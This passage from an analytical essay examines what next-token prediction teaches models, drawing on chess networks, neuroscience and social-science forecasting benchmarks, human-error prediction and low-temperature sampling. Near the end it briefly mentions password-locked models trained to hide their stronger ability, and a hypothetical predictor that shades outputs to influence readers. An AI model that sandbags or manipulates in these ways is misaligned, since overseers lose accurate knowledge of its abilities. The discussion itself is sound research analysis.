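| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 | 478 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 | 440 |
| ChessLFM | 1687 | 2001 | 314 |
| Network in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* | 1658 | 3251 | 1,593 |

The last gain is so large partly because the program ran 100,000 searches per move, while AlphaZero and Leela ran 400. More search had diminishing returns, with the final tenfold increase adding only 137 points.

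Networks without search have also become stronger. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that BT4, a newer Leela network, plays at grandmaster level with one pass per position, while the network of Ruoss and colleagues needs one pass per legal move. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) treats each square of the board as a token and lets the network adapt to how the pieces move. This design added more than 100 rating points to the full Leela program, which still relies on search.

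Learning to predict moves without seeing the reasoning behind them can also prepare a model to reason explicitly later. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters that were pretrained to predict human chess games, then trained on examples of written reasoning, and finally trained with reinforcement learning on puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, a model's pretraining loss (its error in predicting the games) was a good predictor of its final performance.

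## Predicting results and events that the author only recorded

An expert who states a conclusion without the reasoning has still done the reasoning, but someone who reports a measurement or an event only has to record it. A clerk reads a river's level off a gauge, a doctor notes a fever, and a journalist reports an election result. A predictor of their text can't make those observations, so to do better than guessing it needs some knowledge of how rivers, diseases or voters behave.

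That knowledge may save surprisingly few bits. Suppose a laboratory reports an average to two decimal places, and repeated experiments would give averages that scatter in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A predictor that knows the true value exactly still can't tell where on the curve this particular result fell. Its expected loss on the number is

log₂(√(2πe) × 1/0.01) ≈ 8.7 bits

Now suppose the predictor is also unsure of the true value, with a standard deviation of 3. Its bell curve then has a standard deviation of √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.16, and its expected loss is 10.4 bits. Knowing the true value exactly would reduce this loss by 1.7 bits. The remaining 8.7 bits are entropy, which greater intelligence cannot reduce.

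Chaos can raise this floor. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every day, a forecaster who knows the starting state to one part in a thousand has lost all that precision after ten days, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Forecasting each further day requires twice the starting precision, and a text contains a limited number of digits. Unmeasured causes can also raise the floor. If no one recorded the rain upstream, the next reading on a river gauge depends on something missing from the text, and the predictor has to treat its effect as chance even if the rain completely determines the reading.

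Nobody can calculate the floor for real experiments or real news. Researchers have instead compared models with experts on the same outcomes.

### Neuroscience results

The best-known comparison is BrainBench, from *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024). For each of 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023, a neuroscientist wrote a second version with the same background and methods but a different result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or changing every "decreases" to "increases". Human experts had to pick the real version. For the models, the researchers computed the perplexity of both versions and counted the one with lower perplexity as the model's choice, so the test uses the same quantity as pretraining.

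The models averaged 81.4 percent accuracy, and the 171 experts averaged 63.4 percent. The human average rose to 66.2 percent when only answers from people in the top fifth of self-rated expertise on an item were counted. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as larger ones, and base models did better than chat-trained versions, so this ability comes from pretraining.

The models' advantage is modest when measured in bits. If experts and models had each stated their average accuracy as their confidence on every item, the experts would have lost 0.95 bits per choice and the models 0.69, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss. Luo and colleagues note that intrinsic randomness also limits what anyone can predict, as a breeze does when a fan forecasts a table tennis match. Nobody knows how far above the models' 81.4 percent an ideal predictor would score.

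The models might have seen the papers already. Luo and colleagues looked for passages that a model predicts well even though an ordinary compression program can't shrink them much, which is a sign of memorization. They found this sign in the Gettysburg Address but not in the BrainBench abstracts. Models also did no better on papers from early 2023, which were more likely to have leaked as preprints. The most convincing check used a small model trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, without preprints or any of the test items, and that model still beat the experts.

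The possibility that the altered abstracts contained telltale errors is harder to rule out. Luo and colleagues also had GPT-4 write 100 test cases, and their instructions to it list its earlier mistakes, such as reversing a finding but leaving a conclusion that contradicts it. A reader could catch that kind of error without knowing any neuroscience. When the models were given only the altered sentences, their scores fell sharply, so odd wording within those sentences can't explain the result. But the scores would also have fallen if the models had been relying on inconsistencies between those sentences and the rest of the abstract.

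The opening of an abstract may also hint at the results, because scientists write it after they have them. Somebody who found that a drug impairs memory will probably introduce the topic differently from somebody who found that it helps. A predictor that uses these hints is inferring what the author knew, as with the culprit in the detective novel, rather than predicting what the brain would do. Research plans written before the experiment would make a cleaner test.

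*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also did very well on BrainBench. These models read the conclusion before the methods, so they aren't forecasting in the ordinary sense. BrainBench scores the whole abstract, and by the chain rule an ideal predictor would give it the same probability in either direction. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model can tell whether the parts of an abstract belong together, and predicting results from methods is only one of the abilities that help with that.

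The models and the experts seem to make their predictions differently. Item difficulty for people and for a model had a correlation of only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. Luo and colleagues suspect that prediction in neuroscience draws on many noisy signals from different subfields, so step-by-step reasoning wouldn't help much. If they are right, BrainBench supports Yudkowsky's example of the results section in an unexpected way. Models trained on prediction did better than the kind of people who write such sections, but probably because they had absorbed more of the literature than anyone can read, rather than because they thought harder about each experiment.

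### Survey experiments

Social scientists often test a message by showing it to some survey respondents and not to others. The difference between the two groups' average answers is the treatment effect. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 such experiments for their 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. All the experiments used nationally representative samples of Americans, and the researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the effects they hoped for. GPT-4 simulated how people in each condition would answer, and the difference between the conditions' simulated answers was the predicted effect. Across 476 effects, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

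The 2026 *Nature* version of *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4's predictions still correlated highly with the results of studies that nobody had published or posted before its training cutoff, so leaked results can't explain those correlations. On 15 megastudies, which test many interventions at once, the correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

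However, a correlation doesn't measure whether predictions are the right size, and these predictions systematically overestimated the effects. If the true effects are 1, 2 and 3 points and the forecasts are 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect even though every forecast is double the true effect, an error that log loss would penalize.

GPT-4 also didn't need a theory of persuasion, because it only had to write what respondents would write. Comparing those responses gave the effect. Christiano had asked whether a model does its most useful thinking by predicting what a person would say, and here a model could do useful thinking that way. The approach works because these results come from people answering questions, and the training text is full of people doing that. A model can't use the same approach to predict how neurons or rivers behave.

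Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, improved predictions by further training models directly on responses from 210 past experiments. High scores after this training are weaker evidence of what the models learned in pretraining.

### Which research idea will work

Off-the-shelf models did badly on a task that looks similar. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen and colleagues gave models a research goal and two competing ideas, such as two methods for getting a chatbot to break its rules, and asked which idea would score higher on a set of benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than random guessing, even with a tool that looked up related papers. Wen and colleagues had to build a specialized system to do the task, and they concluded that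 the ability needs proper elicitation.

The extra training may have brought out knowledge that the model already had from pretraining, or it may have supplied that knowledge. Comparing the result with BrainBench doesn't settle which, because the two tests differ in more than their subject. Wen and colleagues asked finished chat models a question, whereas BrainBench uses the models' probabilities directly, and Luo and colleagues warn that asking in words can give less reliable judgments. Wen and colleagues also gave the models bare descriptions of two ideas, which lack the hints that BrainBench's abstracts, written in hindsight, may contain.

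*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes a similar approach, training 8-billion-parameter models on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. Researchers tend to publish a method when it beats older ones, so a model could often be right just by picking the idea that sounds newer. Wen and colleagues also tested their system on new, unpublished projects, which had not yet been selected in this way.

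### Forecasting the news

Researchers can test predictions of news events by asking about them before anybody knows the outcome. *ForecastBench* (2024) includes only questions that are still open when a forecaster submits an answer, so the answers can't have leaked. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and programs generate the other half from data series such as share prices. The benchmark compares models with *superforecasters*, people with exceptionally accurate track records. It uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25.

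Superforecasters were clearly ahead of language models in 2024. They still led in October 2025, scoring 0.081 to the best model's 0.101 (lower is better), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The institute projected then that models would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, with entries from xAI and Google DeepMind close behind.

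Results from the forecasting site Metaculus agree. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average score per question of a team of AI forecasters against a team of professionals, where zero would be a tie:

| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
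| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last gap is far too small to be statistically significant, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who had written in 2025 that models couldn't compete with the best people, changed his mind the following August. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament. (He works with a company that builds them.)

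Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters on ForecastBench made their forecasts in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, while AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair, and the Forecasting Research Institute had already listed the age of the human baseline as a caveat.

How these systems are built matters more than the age of the baseline for judging what prediction teaches a model. Cassi's system breaks a question into parts, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes such a forecaster as usually a frontier model with a *scaffold*, a program that guides it through a long research process. The scores therefore reflect the searching and the combining of forecasts as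 well as the models, which have also had a lot of training beyond pretraining.

Many systems also get help from human forecasters. ForecastBench shows its participants the market's price for a question, which amounts to a crowd's probability. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what that is worth on the market questions. The scale below gives 100 for perfect forecasts:

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
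|---|---|
| Always answers 50 percent | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the price exactly | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been shown. None beat it once Dominus corrected for the number of tests, though Cassi and the superforecasters, who had also seen the price, came close.

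The 51.5 mostly reflects the models' lack of news rather than the quality of their pretraining, since they had no tools and no market price. On about half the market questions, the price was already within five percentage points of 0 or 100 percent, so anybody following events would have had a good idea of the answer. A model whose training text ended months earlier can't know that a candidate has since withdrawn, however well it understands politics. Its low score comes from both missing evidence and poor inference, and the comparison doesn't separate the two.

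Researchers sometimes avoid waiting for events by testing on questions that have already resolved. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that reportedly matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, warns about such backtests. A search engine with faulty dates may return an article written after the event, and one such article can be enough to reveal the outcome. In one backtest covered by the review, a system scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111, a difference that leakage or noise could easily produce.

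### Hindsight in the training text

Pretraining is more like a backtest than a live forecast, because developers usually mix texts from all years. A model may read a politician's obituary before it reads coverage of the politician's first campaign, and it can then predict the winner from memory.

Memory helps even more when many documents report the same event. Suppose a thousand articles report that an outsider won an election, and a well-informed forecaster would have given the outsider one chance in sixteen. Compared with that forecast, perfect foresight saves 4 bits on the first article. A model that has memorized the winner by the second article saves 4 bits on each of the other 999, or 3,996 bits in all. For famous events, memory therefore reduces log loss far more than foresight does.

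Memorizing a result that appears in only one obscure paper doesn't help a model predict any other text, so the model gains only from learning patterns that carry over to other experiments. Luo and colleagues found signs of this in Galactica, a family of models whose training texts are known. Scientific articles in the training data looked no more memorized than articles outside it, and the researchers suggest that models store such papers as general patterns. Yudkowsky's example of results sections illustrates this better than his example of news stories.

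Training also reveals the answer after each guess. When a model gives a surprising result almost no probability, the loss is high, and training adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives similar results more probability. Over millions of papers, a model may learn a lot about the world this way without having foreseen any one discovery. So evidence that a model has learned from reports of experiments doesn't show that it could have predicted the results beforehand.

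### Models trained only on old text

One way to remove hindsight is to train a model only on text written up to a chosen date. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, built a series of such models for finance research. They treat the models' accuracy as a conservative lower bound on how much of the future one could have predicted, because a larger model trained on the same text might do better.

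Other teams have tested models with much earlier training cutoffs. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Its loss on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rise across 2,344 events for a model trained on text up to 1913. A modern model, Llama 3.1 8B, had about the same loss on events from every period.

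This confirms that the old models lack hindsight, but it is weak evidence about their foresight. A sentence about a satellite launch would be hard for a model from 1913 to predict, even if the model gave space travel a high probability, because the names and vocabulary would be new. A fairer test would pair each event with a plausible alternative that didn't happen, word both in the language of the time, and compare their probabilities as BrainBench does.

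Keeping later knowledge out is also difficult. Scanned books carry library stamps, catalog entries and modern editors' notes, and a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". Levine and colleagues' model could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name his New Deal laws. Training a model to answer questions can introduce modern ideas too. To prevent this, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues accepted a training answer only if its words, apart from a short list of function words, came from a source passage written before 1914.

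Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed the more demanding test of whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article that draws on reporting in *Nature*, describes a similar attempt by Michael Hla, an independent researcher. Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it observations that had puzzled physicists of the time. When given the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. Mostly, though, it imitated the style of old physics writing without making progress.

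Such failures are weak evidence about prediction in general, because the models are weak in other ways. In tests by Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, the 1930 model answered 56 percent of a set of easy science questions correctly, while a modern model less than a third its size answered 77 percent. Some of those questions require later knowledge, but Levine and colleagues found that removing anachronistic questions only halved the gap between their model and a modern one with the same design. Old text is scarce and badly scanned. A model trained only on text up to 1911 but as capable as the best current ones would be a far better test, but nobody has enough text to train one.

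Zhang also describes an experiment that avoids the problem of old text by using an artificial world. Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws, to see whether it would arrive at the law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but when the researchers looked for the law behind its predictions, they found a different one for each system, and all of them were wrong. Reeves argues that predicting case histories ever more accurately will at some point require a theory of the disease. The experiment suggests that this point can come late, because a collection of local rules can lower the loss for a long time before a single theory becomes the easier way to lower it further.

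## Predicting human mistakes, and the ability that human-level samples can hide

People usually record events correctly but often make mistakes when they calculate or choose. Like Yudkowsky's actress, a predictor has to anticipate these mistakes but need not be error-prone itself.

A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will solve 52 − 38 by working out 8 − 2 = 6 and 5 − 3 = 2, and write 26 instead of 14. The pupil needs only this one method and doesn't know it is faulty. A predictor that reads worksheets from the whole class needs the correct method, the faulty one and a probability for each.

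Suppose one pupil in ten uses the faulty method every time. The others use the correct method but slip on 5 percent of problems, and a slip is equally likely to produce any of ten wrong answers, including the one the faulty method gives. By Bayes' rule, the predictor should then give these probabilities for the answer to 52 − 38:

| Earlier answer on the worksheet | Probability of 14 | Probability of 26 |
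|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 10.5% |
| 68 − 25 = 43 | 85.1% | 10.9% |
| 63 − 27 = 44 | 4.1% | 95.7% |

The second row hardly differs from the first because both methods give 43. In the third row, the correct answer would have been 36, and the faulty method gives 44. If this pupil goes on to write 26, the predictor loses only 0.06 bits. A predictor that knew the correct method and the rate of slips, but not the faulty method, would lose 7.6 bits.

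The faulty method is predictable because the pupil applies it consistently, but the individual random slips are not. Predicting the pupil's answers therefore takes more knowledge than the pupil has, but no more than a good teacher who marks the worksheets has.

### Chess players' blunders

Chess allows a large-scale test of this kind of prediction because websites store millions of games with the players' ratings. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) measured how often programs chose the move a person had played. Stockfish matched people's moves 33 to 41 percent of the time, depending on how far ahead it searched, and Leela Chess Zero at most 46 percent. Limiting Stockfish's search made it play worse but not more like a weak human, and the strongest version was the best predictor of even fairly weak players' moves.

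They then trained nine networks, called Maia, to predict human moves. Each learned from 12 million games between players in one rating band, with the bands ranging from 1100 to 1900. The best network matched 52.9 percent of moves, and each did best on players rated close to its training band. Adding a search through possible continuations, which makes a chess program much stronger, lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

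McIlroy-Young's team defined a *blunder* as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. All the programs predicted bad moves less accurately than good ones, but Maia beat Leela on moves of nearly every quality, including blunders. The team also trained a separate network to predict only whether the next move would be a blunder. Given the position, the players' ratings and the clock, it was right 71.7 percent of the time on a test where half the moves were blunders.

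Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, replaced the nine networks with one that takes the players' ratings as an input. These are the percentages of moves that each program matched, for three groups of players from weakest to strongest:

| Players | Stockfish, deepest search tested | Leela, strongest version tested | Best Maia network for the group | Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 36.9 | 40.0 | 51.5 | 51.7 |
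| Advanced | 39.8 | 44.3 | 52.6 | 54.2 |
| Master | 44.6 | 47.8 | 53.2 | 53.9 |

The engines are better at predicting stronger players, whose moves are more often the best ones. Maia-2's probability for the correct move rises steadily with the player's rating in 27 percent of a random sample of positions, compared with 1 percent for the separate Maia networks.

Maia-3, by Monroe and colleagues, matched 57.1 percent of human moves on a different test set. On the same positions, Maia-2 matched 52.0 percent and GPT-3.5, a general language model from OpenAI, matched 53.7 percent. GPT-3.5 had the advantage of receiving the earlier moves as input, while Maia-2 received only the current board. Still, a model trained mostly on ordinary text predicted human moves about as well as a network built for the purpose.

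Nobody knows how much of the remaining 43 percent a better predictor could get right. Two players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position, and a prediction based only on the rating can't match both. Further training on one person's games improved Maia's accuracy on that person by 4 to 5 percentage points, but it took at least 5,000 games, according to the review of earlier work in *Matilda* (2026). A later method, Maia4All, needs only about 20 because it starts from similar players. A model that adapts to an individual in this way is a modest version of the mind in Yudkowsky's "mongo" example.

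### Predicting choices in psychology experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to predict human behavior much more broadly. They collected more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments, wrote them out as text, and further trained a version of Meta's language model Llama on these transcripts. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted people's choices better than existing psychological models in 159 of the 160 experiments, according to *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critique of the work.

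Many of Centaur's critics accept that it predicts well but deny that it explains anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behavior without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) argues that Centaur only predicts how a story about a participant continues, rather than taking part in the experiment itself. This is a serious objection to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but predicting how a text continues is what any next-token predictor does.

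Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether it needs to understand the task at all. They took the four tasks on which Centaur did best and changed the text in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the description of each trial. Centaur still beat the psychological models on all four tasks.
- They replaced the instructions with an order always to answer J. Centaur again beat the psychological models on all four.
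- They removed everything except the participant's choices. Centaur still beat the psychological models on two of the four.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, such as a participant's tendency to repeat or alternate answers. The third test supports this well. The second is weaker evidence than it looks, because the real participants never received the order to answer J, and the transcript shows them pressing other keys. A good predictor should ignore an instruction that the person in the text is plainly not following. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it uses some information about the task.

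Centaur's developers also used it to improve a simple theory. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. The theory held that people choose the product with more positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that broke this rule, where people preferred a product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Replacing the rule with a weighted average of the two considerations gave a short formula that fitted the choices as well as Centaur did.

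### Simulated people who are too accurate

In other tests, Centaur behaved differently from people in ways that make it look superhuman. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers, a psychologist, and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. Critics interviewed by O'Grady (2025) for *Science* pointed out that it can recall far more digits than people can.

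A predictor of human text, like a theory of human memory, is wrong if it assumes perfect recall. Suppose people remember the twelfth digit of a long list correctly 30 percent of the time, and otherwise write one of the other nine digits at random. A predictor that gives the correct digit a probability of 99 percent has an average log loss of 6.9 bits. The loss is 3.1 bits for a predictor that knows how often people forget, and 3.3 bits for one that ignores the list and gives all ten digits equal odds. Log loss therefore heavily penalizes a predictor that expects people to remember much better than they do. Training a model on enough transcripts of such experiments would strongly push it to learn how people forget.

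Researchers have found the same fault in ordinary language models. In 2023 Gati Aher, Rosa Arriaga and Adam Kalai asked models to simulate groups of people answering general-knowledge questions. Some of the models, including GPT-4, gave far more accurate answers than people do, which they called a "hyper-accuracy distortion". In 2024 Ryan Liu and colleagues had models predict people's choices between gambles. Many people would take a guaranteed $45 over a 50% chance of $100, although the gamble pays $50 on average. The models' predictions followed the average payoff more closely than people's actual choices do.

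A simulated pupil can also make a believable mistake while drawing on knowledge that the real pupil lacks. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) review recent work in *Playing Dumb* and note that some models simulate novices more realistically than others, and that simulated novices may keep an expert's reasoning. Testing a lesson on such pupils would give misleading results, even if the number of wrong answers looked right.

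These findings are weak evidence about what pretraining teaches. Most of the models had been trained further to give helpful and correct answers, and the researchers instructed them to act like someone else. A base model that continues a pupil's half-finished worksheet has a different task, and the worksheet provides evidence of the pupil's ability.

### Why accurate predictors write mediocre text

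A predictor that has learned the true probabilities of the pupils' answers will get sums wrong when it writes. Without any earlier answers to go on, it gives 26 as the answer to 52 − 38 about one time in ten, because that is how often the pupils do. It may well have computed 14 as well, but training rewards it for matching the pupils. A model that gave 14 a probability of 1 would have an infinite loss the first time a pupil wrote something else.

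*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof of this. An expert picked at random from a group answers each question. The predictor with the lowest loss averages the experts' probabilities, so the average quality of its sampled answers equals the experts' average quality, which can't be higher than the best expert's. If three experts are right 60, 70 and 80 percent of the time, samples from this predictor are right 70 percent of the time.

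The proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. On a real forum, chemists mostly answer chemistry questions and historians mostly answer history questions. A predictor of that forum could do better across both subjects than any one of its members, even though it only reproduces what they would write. Zhang and colleagues mention that dropping the assumption might allow this, but leave the analysis to later work.

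### Sampling at a low temperature

A model's user can draw tokens with different probabilities from the ones the model gives. Most systems allow this through a setting called *temperature*, written T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. Lower temperatures favor the likelier tokens, and as T approaches zero, the chance of picking the likeliest one approaches 1.

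This can remove mistakes that different authors don't share. Imagine a chess position in which each player finds the best move 40 percent of the time. The table gives the chance that a perfect predictor of these players would play the best move:

| What players do the other 60 percent of the time | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six different blunders, 10 percent each | 40% | 73% | 100% |
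| The same tempting blunder | 40% | 31% | 0% |

In the first row, a low temperature works like a majority vote. The players tend to agree on the good move but make different mistakes, so the vote plays better than any one of them. In the second row, most players make the same mistake, so the vote consistently chooses it.

Zhang and colleagues call it *transcendence* when a model outperforms every expert whose answers it learned from. They proved that sampling at some low temperature produces transcendence if and only if always choosing the most likely answer does. Both work when the model learns from a single expert who is usually right but sometimes answers at random. They also work when it learns from a group of experts who each answer perfectly on their own kind of question and at random on the rest.

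To test the idea, the researchers trained language models with 50 million parameters on the written moves of human chess games from Lichess. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players rated up to 1300 and a third on players rated up to 1500. They did not give the models a board, the rules or the players' ratings. They then rated the models by having them play against Stockfish.

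At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. At that rating, the first model would be expected to score more than 90 percent against the best players in its training data. In an analysis of 100 of this model's games, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that were Stockfish's first choice from 22.6 to 29.6 percent. The chance of winning improved by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by much more in a few positions. This fits the idea that weak players lose through occasional blunders, and that different players blunder in different places.

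The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. They also found that the stronger group's moves varied less, although they could measure this only in positions that occur often, which excludes most of the middlegame.

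So a model can play better chess than its ordinary samples show, and anyone can find the better moves by looking at its probabilities. But the improvement comes from averaging out errors. Zhang and colleagues say their results offer no evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond what a human expert could devise. A low temperature also can't correct an error that the context makes likely. After 63 − 27 = 44, the most likely answer to 52 − 38 is 26, so lowering the temperature makes the model write 26 almost every time.

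### Skill as a hidden variable

Knowing how good a chess player is helps predict their next move. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, looked for an estimate of the player's skill inside models trained only to predict the next character in records of 16 million chess games. The records included the moves but not the players' ratings.

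Karvonen used a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal values as input, to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5 percent of the time on the larger model, which has 50 million parameters, and 69.3 percent of the time on an untrained network of the same design. Some of the signal is therefore available without training, but training added a good deal.

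A probe shows that information is present in the network, not that the network uses it. Karvonen therefore averaged the model's internal values over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. Adding the resulting *skill vector* to the internal values during play should make the model play like a stronger player, and subtracting it should have the opposite effect. These are the larger model's win rates over 5,000 games against the weakest level of Stockfish, with a draw counting as half a win:

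| Start of the game | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

In normal games, adding the vector helped only a little, probably because the model was already playing about as well as it could. The games in the second row began with twenty random moves, which look like the work of terrible players, so a good predictor should expect more terrible moves. The skill probe classified 99.4 percent of such games as low-skill, which supports this explanation. Adding the vector in these games raised the win rate by a factor of 2.6 without teaching the model any chess.

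Anyone who saw only the unmodified games after a random opening would have badly underestimated the model. Unfamiliar positions may also explain some of the weak play, but not the part that the skill vector corrected. The same could happen with text. A prompt full of spelling mistakes and bad arguments is evidence of a careless author, so an accurate predictor should continue it carelessly.

### What a model computes when it plays badly

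Jiao and colleagues tested whether Maia-2 encodes less about a position when it predicts the moves of weak players. They collected more than a million positions in which the network predicts a blunder at the lowest rating but the best move at higher ones. They trained probes on its internal values to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. The probes were about 96 percent accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating. When the network predicted that a weak player would overlook a threat, its internal values still encoded that threat.

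Next they retrained only the last layer, which turns those internal values into moves. They trained a separate version for each of 71 concepts. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4 to 82.8 percent.

The new layer does not seem to have learned much chess for itself. It still reached 80.0 percent when it trained only on internal values from the highest rating, so most of the information it needed was already available in the same form at the lowest rating. A layer trained for one concept also did badly on positions that involved other concepts, which is evidence against a general improvement in play.

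However, the design of the experiment makes a strong result more likely. Maia-2 processes the board before the rating has any influence, so basic facts about the position were always likely to survive. The concepts also describe only the current board, not plans several moves deep. And since the researchers chose positions that Maia-2 solves at a higher rating, the test could recover only ability that the network already displays there. Jiao and colleagues caution that language models may not work the same way.

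A study of Maia-3 suggests that a low rating may also change how the network uses its layers. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) removed the network's *attention heads*, the parts that carry information between squares of the board, one at a time and measured how much each removal changed the network's score for a move. Litman repeated this for ratings from 700 to 2500.

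As the rating rose, the heads that mattered were deeper in the network. For forks, which are moves that attack two pieces at once, the average depth increased by 0.5 to 0.9 layers out of eight. It also increased for quiet moves and even for blunders. At a low rating, the network may therefore skip some of the computation that its deeper layers would do for a strong player. Litman measured where the computation happens, not what the network represents, so this doesn't contradict the results on Maia-2. But it is a reason not to assume that a network always computes the best move first and then outputs a worse one.

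### Samples that show neither ability nor its absence

A model that writes human-level text may therefore have more ability than the text shows. Jiao and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Nobody could have measured the stronger ability from what the models wrote without the password.

But the same text is not evidence of hidden ability. If every pupil in a class used the faulty method, a predictor could reach the lowest possible loss without learning to subtract correctly. Similarly, the Maia network trained on players rated 1100 received little training signal for recognizing moves that such players never find.

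A model can even reproduce a mixture of right and wrong answers without calculating either. If it had read enough worksheets, it could memorize how often pupils answer 52 − 38 with 14 and how often with 26, just as it can memorize small sums. On these problems, its samples and loss would match those of a model that carries out both the correct method and the mistaken one.

Testing the two models on new problems with much larger numbers would distinguish them, because a model can give both answers the right probabilities on those problems only by carrying out both methods.

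## Whether good prediction requires general search inside the model

A network that predicts both the correct and the faulty answer to a subtraction has to carry out two methods, but neither method involves search. Many people nevertheless argue that a good enough predictor must contain optimization. They use that word for at least four different things:

| Term | What the network does | Example |
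|---|---|---|
| Inference over hidden variables | Gives the right probabilities to things the text doesn't state | Working out which loaded coin the author drew |
| Search in one domain | Generates and evaluates candidates for one kind of problem | Comparing lines of play in chess |
| General search | Uses one such procedure for many kinds of problem | Planning chess moves, proofs and journeys with the same machinery |
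| A goal of its own | Chooses outputs for what they will bring about, whatever text it is reading | Shading its predictions to influence a reader |

The mathematics of log loss directly supports only the claim that good prediction requires inference. When the text so far is evidence about the author's plan, a predictor's loss can't get close to the entropy unless its probabilities reflect that evidence. But the predictor can compute those probabilities by any method, and a small table was enough for the two loaded coins.

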